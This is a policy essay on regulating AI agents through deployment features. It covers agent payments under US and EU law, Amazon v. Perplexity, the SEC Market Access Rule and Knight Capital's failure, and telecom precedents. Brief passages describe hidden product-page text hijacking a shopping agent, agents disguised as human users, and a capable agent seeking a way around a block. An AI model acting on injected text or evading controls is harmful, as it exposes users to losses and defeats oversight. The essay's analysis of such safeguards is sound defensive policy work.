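An AI agent's ability to make payments is easier to define than a relationship with a chatbot. Every purchase has an amount, a date and a recipient, and most money moves through banks, card networks and payment companies that already hold licences. Those firms can refuse a payment without knowing anything about the model behind it. But they often cannot tell whether an agent or a person made the payment, and American law does not settle who bears the loss when an attacker hijacks an agent.

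### How an agent buys something

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant to buy a vacuum cleaner for no more than $200. A typical card purchase then goes through six steps:

1. The tenant gives the agent a mandate, meaning an instruction that limits what it may buy. This can be a chat message or a signed digital record.
2. The agent obtains a means of paying. It might use the card number, a login to a shop that has the card on file, or a token, which is a substitute card number that works only under set conditions.
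3. The agent chooses a vacuum cleaner and places the order at the shop's checkout.
4. The shop's bank sends a request through a card network, such as Visa, to the bank that issued the tenant's card.
5. The tenant's bank checks the request against the balance and the tenant's usual spending. It approves the payment, refuses it or asks the tenant to confirm.
6. The shop receives the money, usually within days, and the tenant has some weeks to dispute the charge.

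If the tenant typed the $200 limit in a chat message, only the agent's software has it. When the shop requests $900, the bank sees an ordinary purchase and may well approve it. If the token carries the limit, the network or the bank refuses the payment regardless of the model's output.

Such a cap limits the damage without anyone having to measure the model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent makes 50 purchases a year and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going badly wrong. If the agent can empty an $8,000 account, the expected loss is up to 50 × 0.001 × $8,000, or $400 a year. With a $200 cap, it is up to $10. The cap has to apply to total spending, because a hijacked agent could otherwise empty the account with forty $200 purchases. Stockbrokers already have to apply such limits to customers' orders.

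### When an American payment counts as authorized

In the United States, Regulation E governs debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. It does not protect business accounts, so the letting agency would have to rely on other law and its contract with the bank. Under the definition reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer "furnished the access device", until the consumer tells the bank that this person no longer has permission. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access to the account.

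A tenant who gave the agent a debit card will probably bear the loss if it spends $900 by mistake. If the law treats the agent or its provider as a person, the tenant furnished that person with the card, and if the agent is only a tool, the tenant made the transfer. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* agrees, noting that the law presumes authorization even when an agent exceeds what the consumer intended. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), whose members are mostly banks with more than $10 billion in assets, reaches the same conclusion.

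Lande (2026) warns in *New Reg E Liability* that AI agents could dramatically increase banks' liability under Regulation E. The hardest cases involve prompt injection. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explain that a consumer whom a fraudster tricks into revealing account details has not furnished an access device, so the bank must treat the resulting transfers as unauthorized. If the fraudster instead hides an instruction on a product page and the agent follows it, nobody has tricked the consumer. A court could decide that the fraudster started the transfer without authority, or that the consumer furnished the card to the agent and must bear the loss. Chargeflow (2026), a company that sells software for payment disputes, found no CFPB rule or guidance on agents as of November.

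The answer matters because a consumer's liability for unauthorized payments is small. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) gives the usual caps as $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards, provided the consumer gives adequate notice. A consumer can lose the debit cap by not reporting a transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it. According to *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, in the Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook, a bank cannot raise these limits by contract. For example, it could not make customers who use agents liable for every theft, though the rule does not cover a payment that counts as authorized.

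Credit cards come under a separate rule, Regulation Z. According to Mondaq, a payment is authorized if the person who started it had actual, implied or apparent authority, so a payment by an agent that overspends is arguably authorized. But a cardholder can dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The tenant would have a better chance of recovering the $900 by refusing the vacuum cleaner than by arguing that the agent lacked authority.

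### European approval and licensing rules

The EU's main rules are in its second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) of 2015. For most online payments, a bank must use strong customer authentication, which means checking two of three things: something the customer knows, something they have, and a physical trait such as a fingerprint. Each approval must be for a specific amount and recipient. If the tenant were in the EU, they would therefore get a phone message asking them to approve a €900 payment to a named shop. If they approved it, the payment would be authorized and they would bear the loss.

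This approval step, which IMDA and Meta recommend for agents, is already in law. The bank carries it out, so the agent's provider cannot remove it. However, the bank's message shows the amount and the shop but usually not the goods. If hidden text made the agent order €200 of gift cards for somebody else from the right shop, the message would look correct.

If the tenant did not consent to the payment, the bank normally has to refund it by the end of the next business day. The customer bears at most €50 of the loss unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. If the bank did not require strong authentication, the customer bears nothing unless they acted fraudulently. The bank also has the burden of proof, and a record of the card being used does not necessarily prove that the customer authorized the payment.

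An agent that buys while its user sleeps cannot wait for the user to approve the payment with a fingerprint. It could use the exception that lets a merchant charge a customer under a mandate the customer approved earlier. If the mandate did not fix the sum and the charge was higher than the customer could reasonably have expected, PSD2 gives the customer eight weeks to claim a full refund. The table shows who would probably bear the loss on the $900 or €900 vacuum cleaner, before any claim against the agent's provider.

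| How the buyer paid | The agent overspent by mistake | Hidden text hijacked the agent |
|---|---|---|
| US debit card given to the agent | Buyer | Unsettled |
| US credit card given to the agent | Buyer, unless the buyer can refuse the goods | Unsettled |
| EU card, buyer approved the exact sum | Buyer | Buyer |
| EU card, earlier mandate with no fixed sum | Buyer's bank, if the sum was unexpectedly high | Buyer's bank, on the same condition |

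A bank that refunds a customer can often recover the money from the shop's bank under the card network's rules, so the shop may end up paying for an agent's error.

PSD2 also licenses firms that start payments from bank accounts that customers hold with other companies. If an agent logged in to the tenant's bank and ordered a transfer, its provider would probably need such a licence. A licensed firm needs insurance and at least €50,000 in capital, and it may not hold the customer's money or change the amount or the recipient. In return, banks must let it start payments without requiring it to sign a contract. A bank may block it for suspected fraud but must report the reason to a regulator. If an unauthorized payment goes through, the bank refunds the customer and recovers the money from the firm if the firm was at fault.

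This trigger is based on a deployment feature and has applied since 2018. It covers a firm that starts payments, whatever its size or software. An agent that only fills in a card number at a shop's checkout probably falls outside it.

### Private rules for agent payments

Card networks and technology companies are writing their own rules for agents. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses two cryptographically signed records. The Intent Mandate contains the user's limits, and the Cart Mandate fixes what the agent is about to buy. Anyone who checks the signatures can detect a later change to either record. If an injected instruction swapped the vacuum cleaner for a $900 coffee machine, the order would no longer match the signed limits, and the merchant or the bank could refuse it.

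The protocol protects users much less within those limits. A seller could plant text that steers the agent to a poor vacuum cleaner at $195, and every signature would still be valid. A mandate for "whatever the household needs" barely limits what the agent can buy.

Visa launched a service called Intelligent Commerce Connect in April 2026. According to Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, it gives companies that run agents one place to have them verified and to get payment tokens. A verified agent is easier for a bank to recognize, and so easier for a law to cover. But FBT Gibbons stresses that such services are private infrastructure choices, not consumer protection statutes, although they will shape how banks classify and settle disputes long before courts or legislatures decide the underlying questions. A network could also change its rules without a public vote,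 and those rules don't apply to agents that don't use the network.

### What the AI AGENT Act would require

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a draft federal bill about agents on 29 June 2026. The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) centres on the "custodial user agent", software that a user has expressly authorized to deal with a large online platform on the user's behalf. The dealings must be transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. A large platform is one with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Large platforms can include retailers, social networks, personal finance services and AI services.

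Users would have a right to appoint such an agent to shop, post or change account settings on the same terms as the users themselves. Platforms would have to maintain an interface for these agents and could not favour their own agents. They could charge for heavy use in proportion to its cost and risk. They could set security standards, but would have to file them publicly with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. A platform that shut out an agent for failing those standards would have to report why and give the provider time to fix the fault (the draft suggests 14 days). The provider could appeal to the FTC.

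In return, providers would have to register with the FTC, and their agents would have duties that no contract or user consent could waive. An agent would have to:

- protect the user's data, and not use it for advertising or sell it;
- follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, and not profit at the user's expense;
- act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person;
- keep real-time records of its actions, which the user can see;
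- not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission.

The FTC could deregister a provider that broke these rules. When setting a fine, it would count each affected user as a separate violation, so a fault in a popular agent could lead to a very large fine.

U.S. Senate records show that Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July and that it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, where it remains. Warner cited the break-in at Hugging Face when presenting the bill, though it concerns shopping more than hacking. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the introduced version has the same main parts as the draft.

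The draft AI AGENT Act would apply to agents that access large platforms, whether or not they make payments and regardless of model size or developer revenue. It would not cover an agent that orders from thousands of small shops' websites, but it would fully cover one that only changes privacy settings on a large social network. The definition of a provider also includes people who run an agent for themselves, so someone using OpenClaw at home would have to register before the agent could use a platform's interface. The draft allows registration by self-attestation, but the FTC or an approved certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate each registration, which could mean evaluating many hobbyists.

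### Why a firm might want to be covered

Most of the rules discussed so far only add costs, so a firm gains by falling outside them. Warner's bill also gives something, as PSD2 does for firms that start payments. Let B be the value of the access that comes with registration. The earlier condition for redesigning a product to escape a rule then becomes

C − B > R + V

where C is the cost of complying, R the cost of the redesign and V the value the product loses. Take the earlier figures of $12 million to comply and $3.5 million to escape through a logged-in browser. Suppose they applied to a shopping agent, and registration brought $10 million in extra sales because the agent worked reliably on every large platform. The net cost of complying would be $2 million, and the provider would register.

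A provider's incentive to register depends on how well its agent can work without registering. If unregistered agents can already shop through the user's browser, registration might be worth only $5 million, leaving a net cost of $7 million, and the provider would choose the browser. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and deal with the platform as though they were the user. The bill's definition of a custodial user agent may also exclude an agent that hides what it is, because such an agent does not act in a "transparent" manner. It would then have neither the rights nor the duties of a custodial user agent.

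### Amazon v. Perplexity

A dispute over this kind of agent has reached a federal appeals court. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an assistant that shops on Amazon for its users. According to Mondaq, Amazon alleged that Perplexity disguised Comet as a human user to get past technical barriers. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling.

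Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district court barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's site while the case continued, reasoning that users' permission did not count without Amazon's. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains why the Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for navigating the site but never communicate directly with Amazon's. The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. It also found that Amazon had weak evidence of harm, mostly claims that the assistant might not choose the best product or price.

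The ruling is narrow. The court said that it was not creating a new legal regime for agents, and that Perplexity might still be liable on other grounds, such as tort (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). It also left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service, so Amazon might be able to close the account of a customer who uses an agent, even though it cannot yet stop the company that supplies the agent. On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

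Where the browser runs matters for the choice of trigger because liability may depend on it. Cooley notes that a company might be liable if its own servers contacted the shop's directly. A provider could therefore improve its legal position by moving its agent from its own servers to the customer's computer, even though the agent would buy the same things with the same card and make the same mistakes. The ruling also lowers B, because it makes the unregistered route safer. Warner's bill would be more attractive to providers if platforms could lawfully and reliably keep out unregistered agents, but small developers and people with homemade agents would then lose their current access.

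### Objections to the bill

Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, argues in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026) that the technology the bill needs does not exist yet. The missing pieces include reliable records of what an agent did and why, a dependable way for users to withdraw consent, and better security than anyone now has. A model's written account of its reasoning does not reliably explain its behaviour. When several agents interact, investigators may be unable to tell which one caused a bad result.

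Goodman replies that a law can force technology to improve if public institutions have the capacity to push it, for example by setting standards and funding the science of auditing. The bill would begin this work by directing NIST, the US standards agency, to identify or write standards for verifying agents, revoking their authority and recording their actions.

The draft also requires less record-keeping than the objection implies, because it covers an agent's actions but not its reasons. Recording that an agent paid $900 to a named shop at 14:05 is easy, and the bank has the same information. The objection is much stronger against the duty of loyalty. If an agent recommends a more expensive vacuum cleaner from a company that pays the agent's provider, an investigator has to decide whether the agent served the provider or made a plausible guess about what the tenant wanted. Goodman notes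 that shoppers weigh price against quality, status and ethics, and may never have put those preferences into words.

Payment duties avoid most of this difficulty. A law could require an agent to stay within a signed spending limit and to stop when the user cancels it. An auditor could check both without knowing what the user really wanted.

A more basic gap, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, is that the bill does not allocate losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers. If a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books one that is far more expensive than expected, the bill's duties may let the FTC bring a case but do not directly get the user's money back. The draft would set up a group of agencies to propose ways to prevent harm from agents' fraud, misuse and mistakes, but only harm "to businesses and the Government". The firm also asks how far mandatory access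 would give attackers new ways into platforms.

Enforcement is also in doubt. The Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), and Goodman thinks the registration requirement may depend on more independence than the FTC now has. An agency under political pressure could favour some companies' agents over others'. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also shown little interest in the role. Chargeflow reports that he said in September that this was not the time for new laws on AI agents, and that he warned companies not to use agents to escape blame.

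### Ways round a payment rule

If a law covered any AI product with a payment tool, a provider could remove the tool and still let the agent shop in a browser where the user's card is already on file, much as Comet's assistant does. The table compares this with three other ways of paying.

| Method | What the user's bank can see | Who can stop or reverse a bad payment |
|---|---|---|
| Token issued to the agent | The agent's payment, and its limits | Bank or network beforehand; bank through a dispute |
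| Card saved with a shop | An ordinary purchase by its customer | Bank, if it looks unusual; bank through a dispute |
| Store credit or gift card | Only the earlier top-up | The shop |
| Stablecoins in the user's own wallet | At most, the purchase of the coins | Usually nobody beforehand; sometimes the issuer can freeze coins |

The easiest way for developers to avoid a rule based on payment access is to use cards saved in other software, because the product works as well as before. A better rule would cover any system that can cause a payment without fresh approval from the user, whichever software holds the card details. Banks could also ask for that approval themselves, as European banks do.

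Prepaid balances matter less because a user can lose only the amount loaded, such as $200 on a store card. An agent that switched to prepaid money would therefore escape the rule but also pose less risk. The exception is a balance that refills automatically from a bank account, which a law could treat as access to that account.

Stablecoins, digital tokens that issuers promise to redeem for ordinary currency, are the most serious gap. Software can send them at any hour in very small amounts, which suits agents that buy data or computing time from one another. CBA warns that new payment systems for agents may have fewer consumer protections. In January 2025 the CFPB proposed applying Regulation E to some accounts that hold stablecoins, but it withdrew the proposal that May. Congress then passed a law on licensing stablecoin issuers, but an issuer does not approve each payment and cannot tell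 whether an agent made it.

Nobody yet has good figures on how much money agents lose. Banks record disputes by type, such as fraud or faulty goods, and a purchase through a saved card isn't marked as made by an agent. Surveys measure attitudes instead. Worldpay found that 45% of consumers were ready to let an agent complete a purchase and that 95% had at least one concern about it. Requiring agents' payments to be labeled would cost little where a token already identifies the agent, and it would let regulators find out whether losses justify stricter rules.

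## Finance: the rule on direct access to stock exchanges

Since 2011, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, has required American stockbrokers to put automatic limits on computer trading. Its Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) applies to any broker that can send orders straight to an exchange, regardless of the broker's size or the sophistication of the trading software. This makes it a close precedent for AI rules that target deployment features.

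### Naked access

Only registered brokers and dealers can join a US stock exchange. Each member trades under an identifier and is legally responsible for every order that carries it. Before the rule, many brokers let customers such as hedge funds use their identifiers. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which adopted the rule, distinguishes direct market access, where the customer's orders pass through the broker's systems, from sponsored access, where they bypass those systems. Traders called sponsored access "naked" if nobody checked the orders before they reached the exchange.

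The SEC cites an estimate that naked access accounted for 38% of daily US share trading, and one broker gave a range of 10% to 38%. Customers wanted it because skipping the broker's checks saved time, which mattered when trading systems could respond in less than a millisecond. Sponsored customers could also keep their strategies confidential, and brokers earned volume discounts by pooling many customers' orders under one identifier.

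The danger was that errors could build up before staff noticed them. In the SEC's example, a faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, it will have entered 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Real errors had already happened. In September 2008, one participant's mistaken orders caused Google's shares to fall briefly by as much as 93%. A year later, Southwest Securities announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after another broker trading through it went far past its credit limit.

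### What the broker must check

The rule ended naked access by requiring automatic checks before an order reaches the exchange. The broker's system has to reject an order if:

- it would take the customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit;
- its price or size looks wrong, or it appears to duplicate another order;
- it would break a trading rule, such as a halt in that share, or the customer may not trade that security.

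Only people and accounts the broker has approved may use the system, and the broker's surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

The credit limit counts orders sent, not just trades completed, because a fast program can build up a huge exposure before anyone sees the results. A broker with a sound statistical model may discount orders that are unlikely to go through. The SEC also says that a broker that gives a customer $1 million of credit across five exchanges can set a limit of $200,000 at each, but cannot then raise one limit because the customer has used little of another. Similarly, if a tenant's shopping agent has accounts at five shops and no bank or network tracks the total, a $200 cap means allowing only $40 at each shop.

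The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the checks. Some brokers had relied on customers' assurances that they had their own controls, and the SEC objected that such a customer "would be policing itself". A broker may buy filtering software from an outside company, but that company must be independent of the customer, and only the broker's staff may change the limits. A broker may also sign a written contract assigning some regulatory checks, such as watching for insider trading, to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final investor better. The broker with access to the exchange remains responsible and cannot hand over the credit limits.

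Exclusive control is stricter than what applies to most AI agents, whose users can usually loosen the settings themselves. The case for it is stronger when an agent can harm strangers, as a letting agency's assistant can harm tenants whose records it holds, than when users risk only their own money or files.

Some brokers argued that the exchanges should run the checks, since they could treat every order alike. The SEC let exchanges add filters but kept the duty on brokers. Others thought the rule should cover only naked access. The SEC replied that a broker's own trading could cause the same errors, and that careful brokers already had most of the required controls. Smaller firms warned that they would lose a speed advantage that helped them compete with large ones. The SEC accepted that disadvantage and noted that only 21 of the 1,095 brokers and dealers belonging to an exchange counted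 as small businesses.

The draft rule left a gap for private trading venues, called alternative trading systems. These venues may admit customers who are not brokers, and those customers' orders would have reached the venue without any broker's checks. The final rule requires the venue's operator to run the checks in those cases, so a trader cannot avoid them by changing software or moving to a private venue.

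### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares when it suffered the kind of failure the rule was meant to prevent. Most of the rule had applied since July 2011. The SEC (2011) gave firms until 30 November 2011 to introduce the credit and capital limits, so the rule had been fully in force for eight months when the failure happened.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out what happened. Knight's order router, SMARS, took in a "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to the markets until it had filled the parent. Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors, which was due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It reused the flag, a marker in the order, that had once switched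 Power Peg on.

A technician copied the new code to SMARS's servers over several days but missed one of the eight, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, orders carrying the flag switched on Power Peg on that server. Power Peg had once counted completed trades so that it could stop when the parent order was filled, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting Power Peg. The server therefore kept sending child orders after the parent orders were filled.

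In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led SMARS to send millions of orders, which produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks for more than 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. Its staff made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg there too. Knight lost more than $460 million.

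The rule required controls against both excessive exposure and erroneous orders. The main control Knight lacked was an automatic block on new orders once the whole firm's exposure passed a preset limit. Knight also had no check on orders leaving SMARS, such as a comparison with the orders that had gone in. Its other safeguards could not stop this error.

| What Knight had | Why it did not stop the orders |
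|---|---|
| Checks before orders reached SMARS | The fault arose inside SMARS |
| A cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It did not apply to these 212 orders, which arrived before the market opened |
| A $2 million limit on the account that collected the unmatched trades | Nothing connected the limit to the software that sent orders |
| A screen showing the firm's positions | It showed trades only after they happened, gave no automatic alerts and ran late on busy days |
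| 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them |

Knight built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions in 45 minutes, an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic block set at $2 million would have stopped the orders within a second, faster than any employee watching a screen could have reacted.

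Power Peg was old, simple code, so a rule based on the trading program's capability would not have covered it. The Market Access Rule did cover Knight but did not prevent the loss. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. That October, test data left in a trading system cost Knight nearly $7.5 million, and the firm fixed only that fault. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, but the SEC found that this did not certify that Knight complied.

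Knight agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3% of its loss, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) said the case was the first enforcement action under the rule. A law on AI agents that relied on firms' own assessments would have the same weakness. An inspector could instead ask for a demonstration, such as having an agent in a test account attempt a hundred payments to see whether the limit stops them.

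### Testing and kill switches in Europe

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets, instead regulates "algorithmic trading", in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual features of an order. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) notes that software that only routes an order to a market does not count. This exclusion can cause disputes. For example, Knight's SMARS was a router, but it would probably have met the definition because it also split orders into smaller ones. The American rule avoids this question because it requires brokers to check every order, including those that a person types.

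The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every market it uses ("kill functionality"). The firm must also check orders before sending them, monitor trading in real time and carry out further checks after trades. The British version, the FCA's *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017), requires firms to establish clear methods for developing and testing an algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it. The American rule has no separate testing requirement, but the SEC found that Knight breached its general duty to manage risk because it lacked deployment procedures.

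A good test of the new code on each server would have found Knight's mistake. A kill switch would have helped less, because it cancels waiting orders but cannot reverse completed trades, and someone has to decide to use it. Knight's technicians spent those 45 minutes looking for the fault while the firm stayed connected to the markets, and the SEC concluded that they had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect. A kill switch for an AI agent would have the same limits. It could cancel queued emails and payments but not recall those already sent.

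Although EU countries share the same rules, national supervisors were treating pre-trade controls, testing and outsourced algorithms differently, so ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, issued guidance in February. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* describes the guidance as non-binding and links it to a 2024 review that followed a sudden crash in Nordic markets in 2022.

### Banks that stay just below a threshold

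A broker can avoid the SEC's rule only by giving up its direct access to trading, whereas a bank can avoid a rule based on size by growing more slowly, as American banks have done. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 imposed new requirements on banks with more than $10 billion in assets, including annual stress tests, which estimate losses in a severe recession, and a cap on debit card fees. At $50 billion, banks faced additional capital and liquidity requirements and had to plan for their own failure.

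Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, estimated the cost of these duties from how far banks went to avoid them. Without a threshold, the number of banks falls smoothly as size increases. Before the Act, there were 109 banks with $10–11 billion in assets for every 100 with $9–10 billion. Afterwards there were 42. They found no similar gap at $20 billion or $40 billion, which suggests banks were responding to the rules rather than to round numbers.

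They treated the cost of the rules as a tax on profits that begins at the threshold. A bank that would naturally be slightly too large does better by shrinking, while one far above the threshold does better by paying. In between is a marginal bank, for which both choices are equally profitable. If its natural size is m times the threshold, the cost of the rules as a share of profits is

τ = 1 − (1 + ln m) / m

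The researchers put the marginal bank at about $11 billion, so m is 1.1 and the formula gives roughly 0.4%. Their more precise estimate was 0.41% of annual profits at the $10 billion threshold, plus 0.11% at $50 billion. Together these cost a $50 billion bank about $4.2 million a year. Survey estimates, which often rely on banks' own reports, ranged from 1.8% to 9.9% of profits.

The formula also implies that a bank 1% above the threshold would lose only 0.005% of its profits by shrinking below it, so even a light duty would lead it to shrink. A bank at $20 billion would never shrink to avoid these rules. The same reasoning applies to AI developers with revenue just above California's $500 million threshold, or models just above the EU's compute threshold. A size rule misses some of the firms nearest the threshold, but it still applies to the much larger ones that legislators most want to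 cover.

Much smaller banks also respond to thresholds. *Strategically Staying Small* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes banks keeping their assets just below $250 million, the level at which they faced more demanding reviews of their lending, investment and services under the Community Reinvestment Act.

Setting the threshold too high can do more harm than a little avoidance does. In 2018 Congress raised the main threshold for stricter federal supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion, although the Federal Reserve could still apply some of the stricter rules to banks above $100 billion. Alvero and colleagues found that the estimated cost at $50 billion almost disappeared and the cost at $10 billion fell by about half.

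Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. Under the old threshold it would have faced stricter rules. Those rules might not have saved it, because the bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose, and its depositors withdrew their money within days. Columbia Business School's *Avoiding Future Bank Collapse* argues that recent failures show the need for capital rules, and that banks may exaggerate what such rules cost them.

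### Regulating the activity or the firm

Silicon Valley Bank's failure also illustrates a debate among financial regulators about whether to regulate an activity or the whole firm. Taking deposits that customers can withdraw at any time is normal banking, and so is buying safe long-term bonds. The danger came from doing both on a large scale with too little capital to absorb the losses. A rule covering only deposits or only bonds would not have addressed that danger.

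In *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022) of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, define this distinction precisely. They define an activity-based rule as one that limits a single activity without regard to the rest of the firm, such as a technical standard for payment services. An entity-based rule limits a combination of activities within a firm. Capital requirements are the main example, because they compare a bank's own funds with the risks of everything it owns.

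Borio and colleagues argue that the choice between activity-based and entity-based rules depends on where the danger starts. Activity-based rules work better when an activity can fail even though the firms performing it remain sound, and when regulators can control the activity without looking at the rest of the firm. Entity-based rules work better when a firm's failure would disrupt the activities it performs. Banks borrow heavily and hold assets that they cannot sell quickly, so most rules to prevent financial crises are entity-based. Borio and colleagues recommend using both kinds together where one alone might fail.

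The Market Access Rule is mainly activity-based, since a mistaken order can disrupt a market even if the broker is financially sound. Knight's orders moved prices by more than 10% in 37 stocks, and its losses also threatened the firm.

Borio and colleagues classify a rule by what it limits, not by whom it covers, so an activity-based rule can apply only to certain firms. For example, a cap on mortgage size relative to a home's value is activity-based even if it applies only to banks. In that case, other lenders can offer larger mortgages and the risk moves to them. AI rules that cover only large developers have the same gap when small firms build agents on rented models.

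The debate is sharpest over technology companies that offer financial services. *Regulating big techs in finance* (Carstens, Claessens and colleagues) describes the current approach as activity-based. Some regulators want "same activity, same regulation", but *Fintech regulation* (2021) argues for relying more on entity-based rules. Borio and colleagues think activity-based rules are a natural starting point but generally not enough, because one company may run payments, social media and online shopping, and a failure in one could spread to the others. They suggest such a company may need to put its financial business in a separate legal entity.

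They also argue that an activity-based rule need not treat every firm alike. Regulators can require more of a dominant payment company if a failure there would harm far more people. A law on AI agents could similarly cover every product that makes payments without approval, but require an outside audit only of those with millions of users. The twelve-person firm would still have to apply spending limits.

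The distinction supports different rules for different AI harms. An agent can leak a letting agency's files even if its provider is well run, so a rule on the agent's access is appropriate. Risks that arise inside a frontier laboratory fit the entity-based model better, and Ball and Ramakrishnan draw on financial precedent to argue for a company-based trigger.

### Where the comparison breaks down

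The SEC could make brokers responsible because every order to an exchange must go through one. There are few exchanges, the law restricts who may join them, and members number in the low thousands at most. But an AI agent can reach millions of websites and services, most of which require no licence or even a login. No intermediary sees all its actions, and a person running OpenClaw at home has no equivalent of a broker. The SEC's treatment of private trading venues suggests a partial answer, making the service responsible when nobody earlier in the chain is. Large mail and payment companies could take on that responsibility, but the owner of a small website could not be expected to check every visitor's software.

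Orders are also easier to check than most of what an agent does. Each has a price, a quantity and a security, so a computer can compare it with the market and with the customer's limit. Payments can be checked in a similar way. But an email that reveals a tenant's bank details may look like an ordinary reply, and no numerical limit will separate the two. Exchanges can also sometimes cancel obviously mistaken trades, as they did when errors sent shares in the technology company Rambus down by about 35% in January 2010, whereas a private document can't be made private again once a stranger has read it.

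Brokers have their own strong incentive to run the checks, because they bear the immediate financial risk of every order under their identifier. An AI agent's provider often bears little of the loss when the agent harms its user or a third party. To give providers a similar incentive, legislators would need either larger penalties or a rule that makes providers pay for some of those losses.

The SEC's approach also depends on the trading program being unable to bypass the filter. Power Peg could send orders as fast as its server allowed, but it could not look for a way around a block. A more capable AI agent might do so, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

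## Telecommunications: definitions of internet telephony and autodialers

American telephone law has imposed duties based on technical features for about 50 years. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has had one clear success with this approach, but it has also had to enforce definitions of internet telephone services and automatic dialling machines that missed products people came to use.

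### Any device that passes at the plug

Until 1968 AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, barred customers from attaching equipment it had not supplied. Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, sold the Carterfone, which linked a telephone handset to a two-way radio so that a worker in a remote oil field could talk to someone on an ordinary telephone. In its *Carterfone* decision that year, the FCC struck down the ban and let customers attach devices that did not harm the network. AT&T then required other firms' equipment to connect through a protective unit, which it supplied for a fee.

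The FCC ended that practice with its Part 68 rules, adopted in 1975. A manufacturer could sell any telephone, modem or answering machine that stayed within set limits at the point where it plugged in. The rules list four harms to prevent: electrical danger to telephone company staff, damage to the company's equipment, faults in its billing equipment, and worse service for other customers. Engineers could turn each harm into a limit measurable at the plug, such as a maximum voltage or signal power.

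These limits applied regardless of how a device worked internally, so manufacturers could introduce fax machines and much faster modems without waiting for the FCC to rewrite its definition of a telephone. But the cap on signal power held modems sold as "56k" to about 53 kilobits a second in the United States.

Like the SEC's checks on orders before they reach an exchange, Part 68 applies at a connection every product needs. But it mainly protects the network, not the person who answers the telephone. A machine that rang every extension in a hospital and played an advertisement could pass all of Part 68's electrical tests, and Congress had to regulate such machines in a separate law.

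### Internet calls in one direction

By 2005 many Americans were making calls over the internet, using a technology called voice over internet protocol (VoIP). Some of these services could not connect a caller to 911, the American emergency number, or tell the operator where the caller was. The FCC's *E911 Requirements for IP-Enabled Services* (2005) required "interconnected" VoIP providers to do both within 120 days. It defined an interconnected service by four features:

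1. It allows two-way voice conversation in real time.
2. It needs a broadband connection at the user's location.
3. It needs equipment that works with internet protocol.
4. It generally lets users receive calls from the ordinary telephone network and also place calls to it.

The FCC based this definition on what customers expect. It reasoned that someone whose internet service does nearly everything a telephone does can reasonably expect 911 to work.

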